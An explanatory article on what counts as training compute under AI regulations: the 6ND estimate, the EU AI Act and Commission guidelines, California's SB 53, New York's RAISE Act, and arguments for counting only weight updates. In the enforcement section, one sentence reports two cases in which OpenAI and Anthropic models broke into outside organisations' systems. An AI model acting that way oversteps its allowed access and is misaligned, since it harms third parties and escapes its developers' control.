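# What counts as training compute when regulators set a threshold

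## What a training-compute threshold is and where a model's computation goes

A training-compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model above which a law or regulation places extra duties on its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25. A United States executive order of October 2023 set it at 10^26, but the next administration revoked the order. A developer whose model exceeds the European threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the large-scale risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers of models below the threshold usually don't have these duties.

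Training compute is the total number of operations that go into making a model. A company making a modern model runs its computers for many purposes, from training small trial models to testing the finished product, and people who agree on the arithmetic still disagree about which of these purposes to count.

### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. It measures the amount of work done and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which chip makers quote as a measure of speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second then corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia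 A100, a common data-centre chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second and therefore about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

A language model consists of many adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions the computer slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error.

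In the forward pass, the model computes its prediction. A tiny layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights, one for each pairing of an input with an output. For each weight, the computer does one multiplication (input times weight) and one addition (the product goes into that output's running sum), so the layer takes twelve operations. Layers of any size also take two operations per weight, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP for each token it processes.

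The backward pass then works out how the weights should change, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weight coding model, attributes this to the need for gradients for both the weights and the inputs. A gradient measures how the error would respond to a small change. The weight gradients show which way to adjust each weight, and the input gradients carry the error down to the layer below, which needs them to compute its own gradients. Each set takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the two together take 4N FLOP per token.

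Both passes together cost 6N FLOP per token. For a training run on D tokens, then,

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this estimate when their largest models had about 1.5 billion parameters, and the accounting has outlived that scale. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still starts from two FLOP per parameter per token, and applies the figure to the helper models of reinforcement learning as well.

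Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens of text would take an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 72% of the European threshold. To do that much arithmetic in one week, a company would need about 38,000 A100s running at peak speed, and chips in real training runs operate well below that speed. Training on another 4.7 trillion tokens would put the same model over the threshold.

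The rule leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. This arithmetic uses no parameters and grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues dropped it because it is small when the texts are short relative to the width of the model's layers. For large models it has mostly stayed small. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters. Most of its training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used texts of 131,000. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. A model trained mainly on very long texts would need the detailed count.

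The formula also assumes a dense model, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. A sparse model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are used for any one token, takes about as much computation per token as a dense model with 32 billion parameters. Erben and colleagues recommend this convention, and *Estimation*, the method guide for the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, also follows it.

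### Why legislators chose this number

Anyone who wants to regulate only the most powerful models needs a way to identify them, preferably before release. Training compute can be estimated before training even starts. A developer about to use tens of thousands of chips for months has to choose the size of the model and the dataset to plan the run, and can estimate the compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. Testing what a model can do is more direct but is possible only after training, and the number of users is known even later. Heim and Koessler emphasize this difference in timing because some precautions, such as guarding the weights against theft, need to be in place during training.

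The figure is also comparable across companies, and outsiders can partly check it. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model or the data. Such checks matter more as developers publish less. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive systems, but analysts can still estimate the compute independently. These estimates can be rough. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of about 31 in either direction for the entries it labels speculative.

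Training compute also tracks spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for one of 10^26 FLOP, assuming a rental price they describe as rather optimistic. A threshold that high spares university groups and most small firms. This protection weakens over time because the computation a dollar buys on AI chips has been doubling about every two years.

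A compute threshold is useful only if compute is related to what a model can do. Some of the evidence for this comes from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, when the developer balances model size and data well. Ten times the compute therefore reduces loss by about 11%. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude, and models with lower loss also tend to do better on practical tasks, though that improvement is less smooth. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Such jumps make compute a poor predictor of any single ability, but they also give regulators a reason to look closely at the models that have used the most compute.

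Heim and Koessler add that the number is hard to game because, with a given architecture and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model. This argument holds only if the count covers the computation that makes the model good. If a developer can move useful work outside the count, it can lower the total without weakening the model.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but consider compute a very crude proxy for risk, because it correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. A large model may pose little risk, and a small specialised one can be hazardous. Researchers used MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, to find tens of thousands of candidate toxic compounds in under six hours. Heim and Koessler want a threshold to serve as an "initial filter", a cheap test that sets aside the great majority of models and marks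 a few for closer study. Evaluations of those few would then be used to decide which safeguards they need. Heim and Koessler compare this filter to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires extra risk assessments for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although reaching that number does not itself make a platform harmful. Erben and colleagues propose a similar use and would set the threshold to catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

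### Where a model's computation goes

The 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP in the example above covers one training run of a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. A company building that model would also do a good deal of computation before and after the run.

The company first trains many small models to find out which mixture of data, architecture and settings will still work at full size. The industry often calls these "derisking runs", according to the research group Epoch AI. Fifty models of 5 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 4% of the main run. Real experimental programmes seem to be far larger. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were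 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The rest went to experiments, generated data, unreleased models and other research. These are shares of money, and because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual operations than of the spending.

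Preparing the training data also uses compute. Much of the data is text that people wrote, but developers increasingly add synthetic data, which an existing model generates. Generating a token takes a forward pass but no backward pass, so it uses about 2 FLOP per parameter of the generating model. If a model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens for the new one, that adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP, equal to 11% of the main run. Companies also use models to grade, filter and rewrite text, which takes a similar amount of compute per token.

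Pre-training follows. This is the large run on the whole body of data, and the 6 × N × D rule fits it best.

The company may also make a smaller, cheaper model by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher. Training the student takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the teacher has to run forward on the same text to supply the answers. If the 100-billion-parameter model teaches a 10-billion-parameter student, the teacher's forward passes take more than three times as much compute as the student's whole training (2 × 100 against 6 × 10). Training the teacher took far more compute still.

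After pre-training, the model can continue a text but is not yet a useful assistant. Post-training begins with fine-tuning on examples of good answers, which is ordinary training on a small dataset. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning the largest Llama 3 model took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, known as rollouts, and a checking program or a separate reward model scores them. The computer then adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. Only this last step changes the weights; generating and scoring are forward passes, some of them through a model that the company will never release.

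Evaluation requires additional forward passes. The company tests the model's abilities and safety during development and again before release, but the tests themselves do not change its weights.

After a model's release, serving it to users can take far more operations than training it did if the model is popular, but a training threshold doesn't count that use. Further training by other companies is harder to exclude. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can continue training the model. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute to Cursor's own post-training.

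Legislators had little reason to worry about this list when they wrote the first thresholds. Pre-training made up 90 to 99% of total training compute when the EU drafted its Act, according to a 2025 essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. In the example, the total would be 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP if pre-training made up 99% of it and 8.0 × 10^24 if it made up 90%, both below 10^25. The training compute of leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so even leaving out 10% of the total made a difference of roughly one month's growth. Heim and Koessler could reasonably write in 2024 that the exact method of measurement was not critical, though they considered whether to include post-training an important question and answered no.

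Post-training has since taken a larger share of compute. Until about September 2024, most language models used a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers then found ways to make reinforcement learning work at much larger scale, in what became known as reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1, an early one, used about 20% of its compute for post-training. If the 100-billion-parameter model had the proportions of Composer 2.5, with 15% of its compute in the original run and 85% in later training, its total would be 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator who counted only pre-training would put it below the European threshold, and one who also counted the later training would put it at nearly five times the threshold. Neither figure includes the trial runs, the model that wrote the synthetic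 data or the training of any teacher, and a regulator would have to decide which of these to count.

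## What the laws and the EU guidance tell developers to count

Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act classifies a model with such capabilities as having systemic risk, which places extra duties on its developer. A developer can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model equally capable. Article 51 doesn't define "cumulative" or list the activities that count as training.

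The legislators put their explanation in recital 111. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law; they create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Under this recital, the total includes the computation used across "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but only for work done "prior to deployment".

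Read on its own, this wording covers reinforcement learning, which is not among the examples but is plainly intended to make a model better. It also covers failed training runs, because the test is what the developer intended rather than the result. It does not seem to cover training after release.

The European Commission, which alone enforces these rules, explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It published the guidelines on 18 July 2025 and formally adopted them in all the EU's official languages that November, with the paragraphs renumbered. They do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that counts differently has to be ready to defend its method.

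### Two meanings of training compute

The Commission uses the phrase "training compute" in two senses because the Act has two tiers of model. The lower tier consists of all general-purpose AI models, whose developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's rough test for this tier is whether the model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The upper tier consists of models with systemic risk.

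A developer counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model" for the 10^23 test, but counts cumulative training compute, which is broader, for the 10^25 threshold.

The two totals can be far apart. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the lower threshold of 10^23. If the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generated a trillion of those tokens, that would take another 8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost nine times as much as the training. The developer would count this computation in the cumulative total but, on the natural reading, could leave it out of the 10^23 test because it updated no parameters in the small model.

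### What goes into the cumulative total

The general rule is that developers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The European Commission considers a complete list of what counts impossible because training methods vary widely and change quickly, but it specifies that compute directly contributing to parameter updates always counts. The rule replaces the recital's test of intention with a test of contribution, so a failed run that was meant to improve the model no longer counts automatically.

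The compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data is not publicly accessible. The developer must include all the forward passes that generated the data, even for data it later discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate them all to find the ten.

This rule can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 12 trillion tokens. If one trillion of those tokens were the best tenth of a 400-billion-parameter model's output, generating the full ten trillion took another 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The cumulative total is 1.52 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. If the same trillion tokens came from a public dataset, the developer could leave out the 8 × 10^24 FLOP and stay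 below the threshold.

The compute used to train earlier models counts toward a new model's total if the developer merges or averages their weights, or starts training from an existing model's weights instead of from random numbers. If a developer starts from weights that took 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and trains for another 3 × 10^24, the new model's total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP.

The total can also keep growing after release. The Commission says a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, and it treats any later work on the model by the same developer as further development of the same model, whether before or after it goes on the market. It expects developers below the threshold to monitor their total throughout this lifecycle. This is hard to reconcile with the recital, which covers only work done before deployment, unless each updated version counts as a new deployment.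 The Commission does not discuss this difficulty.

### What developers may leave out

The Commission then lists six kinds of compute that developers need not include:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to tell from other public data;
- purely diagnostic work that does not improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
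- work that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method, or experiments in synthetic data that fail and whose results the developer discards;
- training the parent models used in distillation, meaning the teachers, even when the parent is an earlier state of the same model;
- training auxiliary models such as reward models and value functions (a value function estimates how well an unfinished attempt is likely to turn out);
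- recomputing activations to save memory.

The last item excludes recomputed activations. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, and the backward pass needs them. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete them and compute them again when required. Recomputing all of them amounts to a second forward pass and raises the compute from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The 100-billion-parameter model would then use 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 7.2 × 10^24, without being any better. Excluding recomputation keeps the total from depending on how much memory a developer had.

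Excluding diagnostic work and recomputation follows from the general rule, since neither improves the model. Excluding the compute used to train teacher and reward models conflicts with that rule. A student model learns its abilities from its teacher, and a reward model guides how another model improves during reinforcement learning, so the compute used to train the teacher or reward model contributes to the result. The Commission gives no reason for these exclusions, but says the list may change as the technology does.

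Under the exclusion for human lessons, rejected samples count if the developer used the rest of the batch. If the developer dropped the whole batch because it was useless, none of it counts, even though generating it took the same compute.

Four common uses of compute are on neither list: generating rollouts in reinforcement learning, running a reward model to score them, running a teacher to supply answers for a student, and filtering human-written text with a model before pre-training. The exclusions cover training teachers and reward models, but not running them. All four uses contribute to what the finished model can do, so the general rule points towards counting them, and a teacher's written answers also look like private synthetic data. A developer who wanted to leave them out would have no express wording to support the argument.

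*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines to mean that a distilled model's training compute includes the compute used to train the original model. The annex on counting expressly excludes the training of parent models, which counts against this reading. But the Commission's broad idea of a lifecycle gives it some support when one company makes both models, because a student distilled from the developer's own large model may count as the same model in another form. The student would then fall under the systemic-risk rules along with its teacher, whatever its own compute total.

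### How the April 2025 draft differed

Three months before it published the guidelines, the Commission sought comment on a different test. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* counted only activities carried out as part of the training or "directly feeding into" it. These included pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and synthetic data generation. It excluded the research, prototyping, smaller test runs and hyperparameter tuning (the search for good training settings) done before the large pre-training run. It also excluded anything that improves a model only while it is in use, such as scaffolding, the software that lets a finished model call tools and work in several steps.

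The draft therefore excluded experiments according to when they took place. Both versions leave trial runs before pre-training out of the total, but they treat experiments during post-training differently. Suppose a developer tries twenty recipes for reinforcement learning on its pre-trained model and keeps one. The draft did not exclude the other nineteen trials, because they took place after pre-training. The final guidelines let the developer leave them out if it learned from them but used none of their weights or data.

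The EU AI Office's earlier version made no exception for public synthetic datasets. It recognised that developers who get synthetic data from someone else may not know how much was generated and rejected, and it allowed reasonable estimates. The Commission's final version partly removes this difficulty by exempting public synthetic data, but it is stricter on private synthetic data because it expressly counts discarded data.

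The draft already counted the training of earlier models whose weights a developer reuses. Its main example was mixture-of-experts, the technique behind sparse models, whereas the final guidelines refer to merging and averaging. The draft had no provision on teacher models, reward models, recomputed activations or evaluations after pre-training. Between April and July, the Commission broadened its general rule and listed more exceptions to it.

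The final text also changed what developers should estimate before they begin. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training starts. Under the draft, the EU AI Office would have asked for an advance estimate of pre-training compute alone, because pre-training still made up "the vast majority" of the total. The European Commission now asks for an advance estimate of the whole cumulative amount. A developer planning 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 4 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning would not have had to notify at the start under the draft, but does under the final text.

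The compute threshold used as a rough test for a general-purpose model also rose from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, and the accepted error in a developer's estimate rose from 5% to 30%.

### The American texts

American lawmakers have written much less about counting. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Both figures were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions. The order did not define training or address synthetic data, fine-tuning or teacher models. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

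California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses the same 10^26 threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative.

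Under this clause, a developer cannot stay below 10^26 by stopping pre-training early and doing the rest as reinforcement learning. The executive order left that question open. SB 53 does not address nearly everything else in dispute, including synthetic data, teacher models, reward models and experiments. Its reference to an "original training run" suggests that trial runs do not count, but the legislature did not say so. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

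Like the executive order, SB 53 counts integer operations, whereas the AI Act counts only floating-point operations. This could matter to a developer that uses integer arithmetic for some of its work, for instance to generate data more cheaply.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of compute to train. It also covered any model distilled from such a model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The act treated the distilled model as a frontier model because of its origin, and did not add the original model's operations to its total. A distilled model trained with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, could therefore fall under the act.

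Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments replaced much of the June wording, so a company with a distilled model should check the amended definition to see whether the June clause still applies.

The table compares the instruments by technique. "Silent" means that the text does not mention the technique, however a court might interpret its general wording.

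| Computation | EU guidelines, cumulative total (2025) | EU draft (April 2025) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (June 2025 wording) | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Counts | Counts | Counts | Silent | Silent |
| Reinforcement learning: weight updates | Counts | Counts | Counts | Silent | Silent |
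| Reinforcement learning: rollouts | Silent; general rule favours counting | Silent | Silent on rollouts as such | Silent | Silent |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, with discards | Counts | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Public synthetic data | Need not count | Counts; no exemption | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Need not count | Silent | Silent | Not added to the total; separate test for the student | Silent |
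| Training a reward model | Need not count | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Merged or reused weights | Counts | Counts | Original run counts when a developer modifies a model; silent on merging | Silent | Silent |
| Exploratory experiments | Need not count | Excluded if before pre-training | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | Need not count | Silent, except on testing before pre-training | Silent | Silent | Silent |
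| Recomputed activations | Need not count | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

### Enforcement and later changes

The European duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, and restrict or withdraw them from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

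A wrong count can lead to a penalty. If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can fine the developer and designate the model as one with systemic risk. The duties for such models then apply from when the model crossed the threshold, not from the date of the designation.

The EU amended the AI Act just before enforcement began, with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and mainly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring. It did not change the counting rules. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows Article 51 unchanged, with the threshold still at 10^25. The Commission also keeps its power under Article 53(5)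 to set methods of measurement and calculation for developers' technical documentation. It would do so by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that, unlike the guidelines, would bind developers.

The debate in Brussels has focused more on where to set the threshold than on what counts toward it. The Commission's internal list of priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments wanted an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. A higher threshold would spare some of their developers the extra duties, but developers near the new threshold would still face the same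 questions about whether to count the compute used for teacher models, rollouts and discarded data.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. More than thirty companies received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their special duties. He infers that the office expects developers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for each tier, which they can hardly do without a compute estimate.

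Safety incidents have drawn most of the attention since then. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, connects requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with two cases from the summer in which their models broke into the systems of outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. She had earlier told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission was also asking about copyright. She did not mention compute totals on either occasion.

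## The case for counting only the computation that shapes the released weights

Under the European Commission's general rule, a developer has to work out which computation contributed to its model's capabilities. Some researchers and companies prefer a narrower total, the update-only count, which covers the computation that changes the released model's weights and any work inseparable from changing them. It excludes failed experiments and abandoned model versions, and the main academic version of the count also excludes generating synthetic data.

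### The industry's guidance

An early version of this argument appeared in the Frontier Model Forum's 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers, and its members have an interest in a low count because the thresholds affect them.

Developers often try several versions of a model and keep one. The Forum would leave out the operations spent on the discarded versions, because information from them is "not explicitly included in the final model". The qualifier "explicitly" matters because a developer that learns from nine failed versions how to train the tenth does carry something over, though through its engineers' knowledge rather than through the weights. The Forum would also leave out recomputed activations, as the Commission later did.

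For products built from several models, the Forum adds up the compute only if the developer has trained the parts together at some point. Suppose a company trains an image model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and a language model with 7.2 × 10^24, connects them, and trains the combination for another 10^23. The Forum would count this as one model with a total of 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company only passes messages between the two, they count as two models, both below the European threshold. The Forum's own example of this second case is a chat model with a separate safety filter.

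The remaining principles limit paperwork. Developers may use approximations that change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring a model's smallest layers. They count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. If several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer reports only the best one in each period, such as every six months. It may choose the best by benchmark scores or by its own overall judgement, so the reported variant may not be the one that used the most compute.

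The brief does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or reward models. Erben and colleagues used the brief as a baseline and tried to fill these gaps in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

### Two questions and a presumption

For any technique whose status is unclear, Erben and colleagues would have the developer answer two questions:

1. Does the work itself change the weights of the model that will be released?
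2. Does it produce model-specific training material, shaped by the state the model has reached so far?

If either answer is yes, the computation counts. Pre-training and fine-tuning count under the first question. The second is needed because some methods use nearly all their compute to produce training material. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to train on the result. Counting only the weight updates would miss more than 99% of that computation. Erben and colleagues count the search because the network's current state guided it, and because the resulting positions would be much less useful for training a different network.

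They call this approach inclusionary by default. They favor it because no regulator can list training methods that nobody has invented yet, and because they don't want developers to have to guess what a future list will contain. A new technique therefore counts toward the total, and the developer may exclude it only if the answer to both questions is no. The presumption applies only to computation "directly contributing" to weight updates. According to the study's annex, developers would typically exclude data preprocessing, failed experiments, and training and running the models that generate synthetic data.

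### The 20% allowance

A developer may also leave out small items if together they make up less than 20% of total training compute. The developer would certify that these items stay under the limit, without submitting a figure for each one. An authority that considered a particular technique risky could still require the developer to count it.

The 20% comes from measurement error. A developer can estimate compute from the running time of its chips or from the size of the model and its data. For 23 models in Epoch AI's database, the two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The geometric mean of the two is within a factor of about 1.18 of each, and Erben and colleagues rounded this up to 20%. They reason that anything smaller can't be distinguished from error in the estimate.

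They apply the allowance to Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. One late stage of its training was direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the model's original training, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The developer could leave this stage out of its compute count even though it directly updates the weights.

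Omitting computation is not quite comparable to measurement error, because an omission always lowers the estimate, while an error can also raise it. A developer whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train could leave out almost a fifth of that and report about 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold.

The missing fifth may also be the most valuable part. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. The extra training for o1 likely took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, partly because o1 also computes for longer before it answers. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that post-training can strengthen the abilities that concern regulators while using little compute, so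 they let the authority demand a count, though the authority must first know that the technique exists.

### Why its defenders leave so much out

Counting only the computation that shapes the released weights omits most of what a large developer computes. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for released models made up less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Defenders of the narrow count think most of the rest has little bearing on any one model.

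Suppose two companies train identical models of 100 billion parameters on the same 12 trillion tokens. One tried forty training recipes before it found a good one, and the other read that recipe in a published paper. An update-only count gives both models 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the forty trials would raise the first company's total, even though its model is no more dangerous. Erben and colleagues regard abandoned experiments as contributions to the field in general, much like the earlier research that every developer uses without counting.

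Epoch AI already uses something close to this convention. It estimates a model's training compute by adding pre-training and post-training compute, and leaves out supporting work such as synthetic data generation. Erben and colleagues used Epoch's data to forecast how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP, so their forecast also roughly follows this convention.

A wider count could also discourage research. Any threshold gives developers a reason to prefer methods that use less compute, and Erben and colleagues worry that this could deter work on methods that need a lot of compute now but might prove useful later. If experiments counted, each trial would bring a company planning a final run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP closer to the threshold for extra duties. Erben and colleagues still advise against exempting safety training, because it often makes a model more capable too and is hard to separate from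 training meant to do that.

Other companies' models are also difficult to trace. UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, draws on 17 models, many of them closed, whose developers have not disclosed how much compute they used for training. A developer that trained on UltraFeedback and had to count the compute behind those models would need figures that only their makers have. Web text is even harder to trace, because a developer often can't tell whether a model wrote a passage, let alone which one. Even with complete records, nobody knows how to convert the training compute of a model that generated data into a share of the new model's abilities.

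The last argument is about fairness between companies that make synthetic data and companies that buy it. Generating a trillion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If only in-house generation counted, a company that generated this data itself would report 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the 100-billion-parameter model, while a company that bought it would report 7.2 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues treat generation as dataset creation, which nobody counts when people write the text, so both companies would report 7.2 × 10^24. The Commission's guidelines can be read as also treating the companies equally, but by counting the compute used to generate any data that is not publicly accessible, whoever generated it. Under that reading, a buyer has to find out from the seller how much compute went into the data, including discarded samples.

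These arguments are persuasive for failed experiments but much less so for synthetic data, which shapes the released model. An update-only count could omit any amount of computation used to generate that data, because the 20% allowance caps only items that would otherwise count. In the earlier example of a developer that generated ten trillion tokens to obtain the best trillion, generation took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and training took 7.2 × 10^24, so an update-only count would leave out more than half of the computation that went into the model.

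### Reusable and model-specific outputs

Erben and colleagues count the compute used to generate another model's output only if a developer could not easily reuse that output. They exclude synthetic text because a developer can store it and train any number of models on it. They include the forward passes of a teacher model that supplies soft labels (its full set of probabilities for each next token) because they consider these labels tailored to the model in training and hard to reuse.

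Soft labels are a poor fit for this category. A finished teacher that reads a fixed text produces the same probabilities regardless of the student or its current state. These probabilities are also easy to reuse. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) describes a method in which the teacher runs once and the developer uses the saved probabilities to train a family of smaller models. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) compares this offline method with an online one, in which the teacher stays in memory and recomputes its probabilities at every step. The offline version usually keeps only the likeliest tokens to save space, but otherwise provides the same training signal at a different time. The study's annex even lets developers exclude computation that they could perform at any point without affecting the outcome of training, a description that fits stored soft labels fairly well.

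The classification makes more sense when the student writes an answer and the teacher then assigns probabilities to each word, because those probabilities depend on what the student can currently do.

Reusing a teacher model's labels also creates an accounting problem. If a 100-billion-parameter teacher labels two trillion tokens, its forward passes take 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 10-billion-parameter student on those tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23, for a total of 5.2 × 10^23. If the developer trains five students on the same labels, it could count the teacher's computation in full toward each student, count it only toward the first, or divide it equally among them. Erben and colleagues don't give a rule for dividing it.

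A developer can avoid the extra forward passes. *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) recommends training the largest model in a series first, storing its probabilities during that run, and using them to train the smaller ones. The forward passes are then part of the large model's training, so there is no separate teacher run to add to a student's total. In the paper's experiment, a student trained this way did slightly better than one trained without a teacher, but worse than one that learned from a finished teacher.

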